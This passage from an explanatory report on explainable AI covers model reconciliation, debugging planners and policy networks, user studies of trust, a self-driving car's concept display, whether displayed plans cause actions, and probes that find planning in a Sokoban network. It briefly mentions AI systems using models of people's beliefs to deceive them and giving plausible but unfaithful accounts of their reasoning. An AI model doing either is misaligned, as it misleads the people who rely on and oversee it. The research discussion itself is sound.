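$$\text{cost}(\pi,\, M + E) = \min_{\pi'} \text{cost}(\pi',\, M + E)$$

Here M + E is the person's model after the corrections, and π′ ranges over all plans valid in it. The equation means that, once the person accepts the corrections, no other plan has a lower cost in their model.

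Suppose the member of staff has two mistaken beliefs, that door A is unlocked and that fetching the key takes 4 moves instead of 5. The program can test each possible set of corrections:

| Corrections | Cheapest route using A | Route using B | Does B look right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | No |
| Fetching the key takes 5 moves | 4 | 7 | No |
| Door A is locked | 4 + 4 = 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Both | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 | Yes |

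The smallest correction that works is "door A is locked". The program leaves out the distance to the key because the person's mistake about it does not affect this choice. If the person had thought that fetching the key took only 1 move, the route through A would still have seemed to take 5 moves after the correction about the door. The program would then have had to correct both beliefs.

To do this, the program needs a reasonable estimate of what the person believes. The contrastive method does not need this estimate, because the person chooses which alternatives to explore. Both methods need a vocabulary that the person and the system share. A planning model written by people usually provides one, with terms such as "door A" and "locked". Sreedharan and colleagues note that systems that learn from data may not provide one, which makes it harder to apply these methods to a policy network.

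Model reconciliation can also mislead people, because it treats the planner's model as correct. If the robot's record of door A is out of date, the program will contradict a person's true belief about the door. A false statement can also make a plan look right, and Sreedharan and colleagues discuss how an AI system could use a model of someone's beliefs to deceive them.

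## Do explicit plans make faults easier to find and trust better founded?

An out-of-date record can mislead people about a plan, but it is also something they can find and correct. Suppose the delivery robot takes corridor B, and a member of staff complains that door A has been unlocked all morning. Going through A would have taken 4 moves instead of 7. If a planner chose the route, a technician can look for faults in four places:

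| Place | Example of a fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The starting facts list door A as locked, but it is unlocked | Compare the facts with the building |
| Goal | The goal is "robot in the office", so a plan that leaves the parcel behind counts as a success | Compare the goal with what the staff want |
| Search | The planner returns the 9-move route with the key, although B takes 7 | Look for a cheaper valid plan |
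| Execution | The plan is "take B", but the robot turns into a storeroom | Compare the robot's movements with the plan |

Here the fault is in the model. The technician changes one fact, from "door A locked" to "door A unlocked", and runs the planner again. Both preconditions of "Take A" now hold, and at 4 moves it is the shortest plan. The goal, the move counts and the action descriptions stay the same.

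A careless repair could still cause a failure later. Deleting the precondition that door A must be unlocked would produce the same plan today, but the next time the caretaker locked the door, the robot would drive up to it anyway.

Someone also has to notice that a fact in the model is wrong, because checking a plan against that model will not reveal the error. The member of staff found the fault by looking at the door. Krarup and colleagues describe an automated drilling project in which users first asked mostly about the model, to make sure it was correct, and asked more about particular actions once they trusted it.

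Faults in the search are easier to find by accident. Many of the random questions that Krarup and colleagues asked about harder problems led to better plans than the original. They attribute this to the added constraints, which can rule out unproductive parts of the search. No question improved the plan on the easier problems, perhaps because the original plans were already optimal.

### Repairing a policy network

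A technician who gets the same complaint about a policy network has much less to work with. The network outputs 0.93 for corridor B, but it has no entry for the door that the technician could correct. The usual repair is to collect situations where the network fails, train it further on them, and retest it, including on the situations it used to handle well.

Each step can go wrong. If door A was locked throughout training, the network will have learned to almost never try it. If it chooses A with a probability of 0.001, for example, a thousand practice runs with the door unlocked would include about one trip through A. PPO learns how good A is only from runs that go through it, so the developers might have to force the robot to explore more, or show it some successful trips first.

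Further training also changes weights that the network uses in other situations. The network might start taking A every day, even when the door is locked, so the developers have to test it with the door locked and unlocked. They also can't easily predict how much new training a repair needs, because a small share of altered levels helped in CoinRun but was not enough in some later maze games.

Editing the network directly is quicker, but an edit can have effects beyond its target, as happened when researchers removed the CoinRun agent's feature for enemies moving left.

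### Testing a network with a planner

Policy networks can still be tested. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 papers published between 2018 and early 2023, more than half of them in the last year or so of that period. Some methods search automatically for failures. For example, a genetic algorithm runs the policy in many test situations, keeps the most promising ones, and combines and alters them to produce the next set.

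Every such search needs a *test oracle*, a way of knowing what the correct result would have been. Policies are hard to test this way because a poor result may be the best one possible. If the robot never reaches the office, the network may have made a mistake, or both corridors may have been blocked.

A planner can serve as the oracle by searching for its own plan from the same situation the network faced. Suppose door A is unlocked, but the network goes through door B and reaches the office in 7 moves. The planner finds a 4-move plan through door A, and a program confirms that the plan works by applying its actions in the model. This confirms a bug, in the sense that a better result was possible from that situation and the network did not achieve it. If no plan reaches the office, the network's failure to get there is not a bug.

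Confirming a bug this way doesn't show which weights caused it or what the network was responding to. The check also depends on the model being accurate. If the model lists door A as unlocked when it is locked, the planner will report a bug in a network that was right to take B. When the planner finds no better plan, the network's choice is confirmed only if the search was thorough enough to find one. If outcomes are partly random, the comparison has to use average results, because one bad run could be bad luck.

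Some tests work even when nobody knows the best result. *Metamorphic testing* changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Mazouni and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two numbers, which must give the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a). One test for self-driving cars adds rain or snow to a road image and checks that the network makes the same decision.

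The delivery robot allows a similar test. Unlocking a door adds options and removes none, so the shortest route cannot get longer. If the network takes B in 7 moves when door A is locked, but fetches the key and goes through A in 9 moves when A is unlocked, the second choice must be a mistake. The tester can tell this without knowing that the shortest route now takes 4 moves.

Other methods check whether a policy is safe rather than whether it is the best possible one. *Deep statistical model checking* runs the network many times inside a formal model of its task and estimates how often a property holds, such as a car reaching the finish without hitting a wall. It does not need the network's weights, and developers have used it to improve policies. A method based on *predicate abstraction* can prove that a policy never reaches an unsafe state. It groups situations by descriptions such as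 "door A is locked" and checks every group that the policy could reach. It needs both the weights and the model, and a person has to supply the descriptions, as with a policy graph.

Networks can be tested, but the tests that come closest to a planner's clarity mostly rely on the same kind of written model that a planner needs. One exception in the review is a method that needs the network's weights but no model of how the world responds. It divides the possible inputs into ranges and calculates the share of them in which the network breaks a rule. This can show that a robot turns towards an obstacle in front of it, but not that its route to the office was 3 moves too long.

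### Confidence felt and confidence warranted

Finding faults matters to the engineers who maintain a system, but other people mostly have to decide whether to rely on it. Their trust is well founded if it is high when the system's decisions are good and low when they are bad. An explanation can make people more confident without making their trust better founded. For example, a faithful explanation based on the robot's out-of-date record of door A would probably reassure someone who had not seen the door, making them more confident in a worse route.

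Krarup and colleagues measured how satisfied people felt. They gave 20 volunteers the plan for the warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, and asked them to imagine working in the warehouse. All could ask contrastive questions and see the resulting plan next to the original. For half, the program also highlighted the differences between the two plans and showed their costs. This group averaged 5.1 questions each, compared with 3.7 in the other group.

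On a five-point scale of satisfaction with the explanations, the median answer was 4 ("somewhat agree") with highlighting and 3 (neutral) without it. So an alternative plan did not satisfy people unless they could easily see how it differed. The reported p-value for the difference between the groups was about 1 in 10 million, but that is consistent with a test that treated every answer as independent, even though each person gave several. The study did not test whether satisfied participants were better at recognising a bad plan.

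Performance on a task is a better measure, because a task has right and wrong answers. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) asked six people to plan deliveries for two trucks with limited fuel. There were 11 possible properties for a plan, such as delivering a certain package or keeping the red truck off a certain road. Each was worth 1 to 3 points, and not all of them could be achieved together. Participants chose the properties they wanted, saw the resulting plan, and could revise their choice up to 10 times.

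Three of the six could also ask why a plan lacked a property. For instance, they might learn that if the blue truck visited the café, either package 3 would go undelivered or packages 2 and 3 would have to travel in different trucks. All three reached 9 points out of 14, after 6.3 rounds on average. Of the three who could not ask questions, one gave up after five rounds. The other two used all 10 rounds and averaged 8.5 points.

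The answers seem to have saved time more than they improved the plans. But all six participants were planning researchers who already knew the method, and the half-point difference between groups of three and two people could easily be chance. Eifler and Hoffmann also advise caution. The participants who could ask questions rated the explanations only moderately helpful, at 3.66 out of 5.

### Judging a robot's plan from its explanation

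The most informative of the planning studies is *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), in which people judged whether plans were good. A robot inside a disaster-damaged building has an accurate map, while a human commander outside has an old one. Rubble may have blocked some paths and opened others.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and marked corrections on the commander's map to justify a plan. Twelve had no limit on how much they marked and mostly corrected every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible. Most of their explanations contained only the corrections that made the plan look like the best one, which is what model reconciliation computes. Participants were more willing to agree that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added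 written comments. Some of these compared the plan's cost with that of an alternative, as a contrastive explanation does.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps and had to say whether the robot's plan was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Most who asked for explanations then judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when an explanation showed only that the plan would work, not that it was the best. A majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

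This is evidence that people can use corrections to a model to assess a plan's quality, but weaker evidence that their trust was well founded. Participants had been warned that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not be carried out, but the experiment included no such plan, and every explanation was true. Participants who trusted the robot completely therefore had no reason to regret it.

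One result suggests that people can be more confident in a worse plan when it is the one they expect. The robot sometimes chose a plan that looked best on the commander's old map rather than the one that was best in the real building. Participants asked for explanations of these plans only about a third of the time, much less often than for the others. Yet these plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best plans.

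Sreedharan and colleagues warn that trust can be "weaponized" and that people readily attribute human qualities to machines. Their example is Eliza, an early chatbot, which its creator shut down after finding his staff confiding in it.

### Studies of readable policies

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) tested whether people prefer readable policies to networks by comparing decision trees, lists of rules and a neural network as decision aids. Participants rated the trees and lists as more helpful than the network and used them more efficiently (p < 0.001 for both).

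Reinforcement learning produces these trees directly, so they are not surrogates for a trained network. During training, each test in the tree weighs several features together and can send an input partly down both branches. The finished tree that people read keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each test and always takes a single branch. It may choose different actions from the trained version, so people should read and rely on the version that will control the agent.

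A more recent study shows how someone can follow a policy without learning much about it. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) built readable surrogates for agents that play Atari games, including PPO agents. In one task, participants saw a game state and the surrogate and had to work out the resulting action. In another, they watched clips of the original agent and the surrogate and rated how much they trusted each one's decisions from 1 to 5.

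The study reports that the method increased people's trust and confidence in the agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, a typical path through the surrogate of the PPO agent tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then feature 4 at most 2,304.729, then feature 2 at most 6,694.608, and ends in "action 7". The features are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. Anyone can follow this path to the right answer, but it does not mention ghosts or pellets, so a reader cannot judge from it whether action 7 is sensible.

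The surrogate is also based on a small sample of the agent's behaviour. The method compares each pair of the game's nine actions to find where the agent switches between them, and fits the surrogate to 36 borderline cases. A rating of 5 for trust in the surrogate would therefore be a poor reason to trust the agent it imitates.

### Explaining a self-driving car

Drivers who supervise a self-driving car need to know when to take over, so misplaced confidence in it is dangerous. Sreedharan and colleagues criticise early versions of Tesla's Autopilot for seeming to rely on drivers being able to return to full alertness whenever the system met something unexpected.

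In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the autonomous-vehicle company Motional published a system in *Nature*, called a Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), that displays reasons for a car's behaviour as it drives. The car's "planner" is a neural network that turns camera and laser-sensor data into a trajectory, the path for the car to follow. A trajectory is readable as a series of future positions, but it does not come from a written model with preconditions and effects. A person who wants to know why the car is about to stop therefore has much the same problem as someone looking at the output of a policy network.

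MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a module that researchers insert into the middle of the planner's network to produce the explanations. The module uses the activity at that point to calculate how strongly concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist" apply. The last part of the network has to use these concepts to choose the trajectory, and the car displays them at the same time. The researchers trained the module on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions.

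The explanations are therefore derived from values inside the network that help to determine the trajectory, so they are much better evidence than an account written afterwards. However, they describe the network with the module in place. Tomov (2026), an engineer at Motional and a senior author of the research, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that this network's driving performance was within 1% of leading driving algorithms. As with surrogates, a similar score does not show that the original network made its decisions for the same reasons.

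Two incidents show what the display can add. In one, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". There was no vehicle there, but the message correctly described what the planner was responding to, which the engineers needed to know to fix the problem.

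In the other incident, the car always stopped in time for a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. The display suggested that it was not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over. Tomov adds that the car had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not basing its decisions on that. After noticing this, the driver became more careful around the cyclist, and later analysis confirmed that the caution was justified.

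The cyclist case is a rare example of an explanation that rightly made someone trust a system less. The explanation also located the fault, though less precisely than a planning model would. The engineers learned that the planner was failing and the backup was working, but they had no single fact to correct and might need to retrain the planner.

Both incidents involved an experimental planner with known gaps, so they do not show how often the display would reveal a fault in a better one. The researchers also ran larger online studies with members of the public, using real driving situations from Las Vegas. The explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do. Prediction is a more useful measure than reported trust because people who trust the car too much will sometimes wrongly predict that it will do the right thing.

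A driving system can also produce explanations with little connection to its policy. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi driven by a reinforcement-learning agent, with a language model that decides when to explain the taxi's behaviour. The language model receives the passenger's latest request, a short description of the manoeuvre, and a summary of the surroundings, including the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle in front and the colour of the next traffic light. None of this comes from inside the policy network, so the language model would receive the same information if two networks braked at the same moment for different reasons.

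Under its instructions, the language model should explain the car's action only if the action conflicts "for a clear safety reason" with the passenger's request. A passenger who has asked to go faster gets an explanation when the car slows down for a red light. If the car brakes for a stopped vehicle that does not exist, the summary contains no safety reason, so under a literal reading of the rule the model tells the passenger nothing.

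## When does a plan explain the decision it accompanies?

The language model in the self-driving taxi could give a passenger a good reason for braking even if the policy network had braked because of something else. A plan can mislead people in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot's screen shows the plan "take B, 7 moves", and the robot then goes through corridor B. Someone who says that the plan explains the robot's choice could mean any of four things:

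| Claim | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|
| The plan describes what comes next | On this trip, the robot goes through B to the office |
| The plan justifies the action | B is the best route, because using A would take 9 moves |
| The plan predicts behaviour | People who read the screen can tell which way the robot will go, on this trip and on others |
| The plan caused the action | The robot went through B because its program was following this plan |

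A plan can describe, justify and predict the robot's behaviour without causing it. Suppose engineers trained a policy network to copy the planner, with door A sometimes locked and sometimes unlocked, until the two always agreed. Suppose they then connected the network to the wheels and the planner only to the screen. The plan on the screen would be accurate, its comparison with A would be sound, and anyone could use it to predict the robot's route. But the robot would make the same trips if somebody switched the planner off. The plan matches the trip because the planner and the network receive the same information about the door.

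The other claims can also be true of a plan separately. If the network had trained only with door A locked, the plan would describe and justify today's trip but give the wrong forecast for a day when the door is open. A planner with an out-of-date record of the door can cause a trip through B when B is not the best choice.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates the reasons that favour an action from the reasons that motivated it. One reason to tax sugary drinks is that the tax might reduce child obesity, but a government might introduce it because its members have invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks. Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason (Speaks, 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). A good argument for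 taking B is therefore not evidence that the robot's program used that argument.

### Testing whether the plan caused the action

Four tests bear on the causal claim. The easiest is to check that the plan existed before the action. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a system designed to pass this test, for robots whose programs store beliefs, goals and adopted plans. The robot marks the steps of a new plan that do not usually follow the step before, and explains each marked step just before carrying it out. For example, if the robot unexpectedly heads for the dishwasher, it can explain that the door is closed and that it intends to open it. A policy graph's answer to "how will you do it?" does not pass, because a program assembles the steps from records of past behaviour. Timing alone proves little, however, since the robot with the copied network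 also shows its plan before it moves.

A better test is to change the plan and see whether the action changes as predicted. The engineers replace "take B" with "fetch key, unlock A, take A", and leave the door and everything the robot can observe unchanged. If the plan controls the robot, it should now fetch the key. If it still takes B, the plan on the screen did not control its action. Researchers can attempt a similar test on plans hidden inside a network by altering the network's internal activity.

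The change has to be to the plan's content, because a plan can cause an action in the wrong way. Davidson's example, which Speaks quotes, is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do this. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip by accident. The want and the belief caused the movement, but he did not choose to let go. Similarly, the robot's planner might use so much computing power that the motor controller times out and falls back on its default route, which happens to be B. Making the plan "take B" would then have caused the robot to take B, but so would making any other plan that took as long to compute.

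Another test is to remove the plan and see whether the robot chooses worse. The engineers need to compare many trips, with the doors in different states, because a robot without a plan could still take B by luck. The robot might also fail just because its program stalls when the plan is missing. Testing it with an irrelevant plan, as well as with no plan, would help to rule this out.

Finally, the engineers should check whether some other process would have produced the same action anyway. This test is harder to carry out than the others, and its result is more likely to be misread.

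### When a habit and a plan agree

An action is *overdetermined* when more than one process was enough to produce it. Suppose the robot has both a planner and a policy network that has learned to take B. Here is what would happen in three versions of the robot, each with a different way of combining the two:

| Test | Follows the plan, with the network as a backup | Follows the network and only displays the plan | Moves only if the plan and the network agree |
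|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Takes B | Takes B | Takes B |
| Change the plan to the route with the key | Fetches the key | Takes B | Stops |
| Remove the plan | Takes B | Takes B | Stops |
| Change the network so that it prefers the key | Takes B | Fetches the key | Stops |

Changing the plan and the network separately distinguishes the robot that follows its plan from the one that only displays it. Removing the plan does not, because the network takes over in the first robot and already controlled the second. The first robot, which has the network as a backup, took B because it was following the plan, though it would have taken B without the plan too. So if another process would have led to the same action, the plan was not necessary on that occasion, but it may still have led to the action.

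Psychologists face the same problem with animals and people. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) attributes habits to model-free learning and plans to a learned model of the world. In an experiment it describes, rats learned to press a lever for food. While the food was good, either a habit or a plan would have led a rat to press. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, as a planner would, but extensively trained rats kept pressing.

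The rats also show that control can shift from planning to habit with practice. The result of a test on the robot's first day may not apply after a thousand deliveries if its program has started to reuse stored routes. People's choices also look more habitual when they have to hold other things in memory, so the same person may plan in one situation and not in another.

The equivalent experiment for the robot is to unlock door A, but the result could be ambiguous. A robot that still takes B may be acting from habit, or it may be following a plan based on an out-of-date record. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) traces this kind of difficulty to the definition of a habit. Calling behaviour habitual usually implies that no representation of a goal helped to cause it, which is hard to establish by experiment. With the robot, the engineers can at least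 correct the record and repeat the test.

People are poor at judging such cases from observation. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which someone walked home from work by the same route either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Among those who saw two trips, 94% predicted that the walker would take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who saw eight. Yet in an earlier study of a virtual maze, most people who had repeated a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that later opened. The participants who saw the map expected habit to have some effect, but they probably underestimated it.

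People tend to underestimate the role of habit when they explain their own behavior. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, coffee drinkers said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. When researchers recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, the two influences were equally strong. The study, *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, found that people still overlooked habits when they had an incentive to be accurate. Even a person's sincere account of their reasons is therefore weak evidence of why they acted, and the plans that language models write need testing too.

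### Why explanations by purpose are convincing

People may overlook habits partly because they usually explain deliberate actions by citing beliefs and desires. The psychologist Bertram Malle divides explanations of intentional action into three types, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises. *Reasons* are the beliefs and desires that led a person to act. The *causal history of reasons* is the background that produced them, such as upbringing or character. *Enabling factors* explain how the action succeeded rather than why the person tried it.

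In *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, Knobe and Malle consider two explanations of why Jessie punishes her son. "She thought he broke the window" gives her reason, while "She is a tyrant" gives part of the causal history of that reason, since Jessie would hardly have thought, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." Reasons make up about three quarters of people's explanations of intentional behaviour, according to research by Malle cited by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues.

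The delivery robot's reason for taking corridor B might be "to reach the office quickly, and door A is locked". An enabling factor might be that corridor B was clear. The causal history might be that trips through B earned more reward during training. A policy network has that training history whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the reason. A plan is convincing partly because it includes what people expect in a reason, namely a goal and facts that make the action a sensible way to achieve it.

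People also expect this kind of explanation from machines. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the humanlike explanations that participants expected from robots mostly cited what the robot perceived, wanted or thought. Very few mentioned feelings, and only two explicitly mentioned an alternative action.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), 54 people explained a car's actions in short driving scenes and another 382 rated the explanations. Raters preferred explanations written to say how the car's actions served its goal over ones describing what would have made it act differently. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the better and more trustworthy they tended to find it. The people explaining the actions were just as likely to refer to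 mental states when told that the car drove itself. But the scenes were animations, and nobody checked the explanations against the workings of a real car, so the ratings cannot establish which explanations are accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call these two qualities *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's reasoning.

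Helping people do a task better does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the program worked. By the same reasoning, the evidence that the self-driving car's display is faithful comes from how engineers built it, not from how well it helps people predict the car.

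Jacovi and Goldberg also say that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the system would not need the explanation. This is too strict for a planner whose code an engineer can read, since the engineer may understand the program and still need to know which of many facts determined the route. But their related warning that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it does apply to planners, because the wheels may not be following even a readable plan.

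One common test rests on the assumption that if two systems make the same decisions, they must reason in the same way. The robot with the copied network is a counterexample. Another test, called *erasure*, removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the decision changes. It works on the same principle as removing a plan, and a backup process can make it fail in the same way.

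Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to be perfectly faithful, and recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. A robot's plan might faithfully explain which corridor it takes but not how it swerves around people. If changing the plan redirected the robot on 95 of 100 test trips, reporting that figure would be more useful than calling the plan faithful or unfaithful.

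### Is good prediction enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would not require a plan to exist inside the robot. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone can take the *physical stance* and work from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature, or take the *design stance* and work from how its program is supposed to run. A human opponent can rarely do either, and so takes the *intentional stance*. The opponent assumes that the computer is rational, works out what information and goals it has, and predicts that it will make the best move.

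Dennett argues in *True Believers* (1981) that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great variety really does have beliefs, "whatever its innards", as he puts it in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). On this view, "the robot took B because it wanted to reach the office quickly and believed that door A was locked" can legitimately explain what the robot with the copied network did, even though the planner does not control its wheels.

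The standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because the predictions must still hold when circumstances change. The CoinRun agents seemed to be seeking the coin until researchers moved it. Gyevnar and colleagues explain why correctly identifying a goal is useful: someone who intends to drive home will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed. Blocking an agent's usual route is therefore a good way to test a claim about its goal.

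The opposing view is that whether a plan explains a decision depends only on the mechanism that produced the decision. Dennett describes a version in which having a belief is like having a virus, because both are objective facts about a person's internal state that a sufficiently advanced physiology could establish regardless of what the person said or did. On this view, predicting the robot's behavior, however successfully, cannot make the plan on the screen the reason for the trip.

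Davidson argued that reasons cause actions, since nothing else explains the "because" in "she did it because she had this reason". Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks other philosophers have answered this challenge but reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. People often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. That argument is weaker for machines, because engineers trained the copied network to agree with the planner. Their agreement is therefore not a coincidence, but it is also not evidence that the displayed plan controls the network's actions.

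The two views conflict less once we specify what is being explained. Dennett's test can support the claim that the robot as a whole acts as if it wants to get to the office quickly, but not the claim that the plan on the screen controls the wheels, which is about how the robot's parts are connected. Only the claim about the plan implies that changing the plan will change the route.

### What each purpose requires

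Dennett notes that a person can switch stances toward a computer, taking the intentional stance to compete against it, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) likewise suggest in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that the person receiving an explanation should ask, "What will I do with the explanation?"

A plan only has to predict well to be useful for forecasting. A porter who wants to keep a trolley out of the robot's way can rely on the screen of the robot with the copied network, if someone has tested it in the situations the porter will meet. A manager who only wants to know whether B is a sensible route needs a justification, and the comparison of 7 moves with 9 provides one.

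Engineers can debug a decision by correcting its plan only if the plan caused the decision. In the robot with the copied network, correcting a wrong record of door A in the planner will change the plan on the screen but not the robot's route. If a habit and a plan agree on a bad action, engineers have to find and correct both, because removing only one could leave the behaviour unchanged.

Accountability usually requires knowing both the justification for a decision and its cause. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* argues that autonomous agents must be able to explain "the reasoning that produced their choices" before people will trust them. If a robot blocks a fire exit, a good argument for its route is not enough to determine who is responsible. Investigators also need to know whether the robot was following a goal set by staff, a mistaken record or an untested network.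 If it was following a plan, the people who approved the plan may be responsible even if the network would have chosen the same route.

A robot's knowledge of cause and effect does not by itself meet this requirement. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes causality as fundamental to robots that people can regard as credible, safe and reliable, and has robots build explanations from the causes and effects they have learned. But a robot could have an accurate causal model of doors and keys and still give a false account of why it took corridor B.

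### Explaining the plan itself

Even a plan that passes every test explains only the robot's steps. In the route through door A, the plan shows that the robot fetches the key to unlock the door. It doesn't explain why the program chose this plan, why it had this goal, or why its model represented the world as it did. Answering one of these questions often raises another.

Early *expert systems*, which applied written rules to problems such as diagnosis, could list the rules that had led to a conclusion. Čyras and colleagues note that these lists explained too little about the system's goals and its strategy for solving problems. Later systems added explanations of strategy. Čyras and colleagues argue that modern reasoning systems are hardly explainable "just by virtue of being symbolic". A plan is likewise hardly explainable just because its words are readable.

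For the robot, the choice of plan depends on how thoroughly the program searched. Staff set the goal, and the caretaker's record showed that door A is locked. Each of these has earlier causes too. Staff may have made speed the goal after complaints about late parcels, which could be why the model counts moves and ignores how crowded a corridor is.

Dennett observes that a series of "Why?" questions about a person's actions usually ends at a basic desire such as comfort or survival, because nobody needs a further motive for wanting those. Such questions about a planner often lead to a decision made by someone who can be asked about it, while questions about a learned component lead back to its training. If a neural network decides which parcel comes first and a planner then works out the route, the plan can explain why the robot fetched the key, but the choice of parcel is as hard to explain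 as any other output of a policy network.

How far an explanation needs to go depends on its purpose. A technician who finds that the record of door A is out of date can correct it and stop there. An investigator may also need to know who was supposed to update the record, and why the designers let the robot rely on a record that nobody checked.

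## Can a network trained without a model contain a plan?

Engineers can test whether the delivery robot follows the plan on its screen by editing the plan and watching where the robot goes. A policy network doesn't display a plan, so if it contains one, researchers have to find it among the network's numbers before they can edit it.

The clearest evidence that a network trained without a model can contain a plan comes from one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

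In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can leave it stuck in a corner and make the level impossible to solve. Levels in the standard collection have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The main training set has 900,000 levels, and researchers test agents on levels the agents have not seen.

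### Why thinking time suggested planning

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban and several other games. DRC is a kind of LSTM whose memory has the same layout as the game board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The network updates a square's numbers using those in the 3-by-3 patch around it, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each of these runs is called a *tick*.

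Guez and colleagues trained DRC with IMPALA rather than PPO. IMPALA, which corrects for experience gathered by slightly older versions of the policy, is also a model-free method with an actor and a critic. DRC also learned well with A3C, the method used to train the Atari agents in Greydanus and colleagues' heat-map study. Both methods are similar enough to PPO for the results to be relevant, but the results are not direct evidence about PPO agents.

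After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of the test levels. An agent designed to simulate possible futures solved 84%. DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of four.

The most suggestive result came from giving the trained network more time. Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level, so that the network processed the same picture repeatedly. This improved performance by about 5% on a harder set of levels. Extra steps would let a search look further ahead, but they should not help a network that simply reacts to the picture. An LSTM without the grid layout showed no such improvement.

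Still, the network could have been refining a rule of thumb that involved no future steps. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The delivery robot's copied network is one example.

### Reading the plan with linear probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, searched a DRC network for a plan. They began by guessing what it might consist of, and settled on two questions about every square of the board:

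- Will the agent step onto this square later and, if so, from which direction will it come next time?
- Will the agent push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction will it push next time?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after a game had finished.

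They then trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that test whether a concept can be read from a network's internal activity. If g is the list of 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square, the probe gives each answer k the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and chooses the answer with the highest score. The five lists of weights, w_k, contain 160 numbers in total. A probe this small cannot solve a Sokoban level, so if it predicts the agent's future well, the network must have done most of the work.

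To check this, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board, and these did far worse than the probes trained on the network's activity. Giving the latter the activity at surrounding squares as well hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its information about each square's future at that square.

When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although an arrow was sometimes missing. The arrows also changed as the network ran. In some levels they first followed a shorter route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked.

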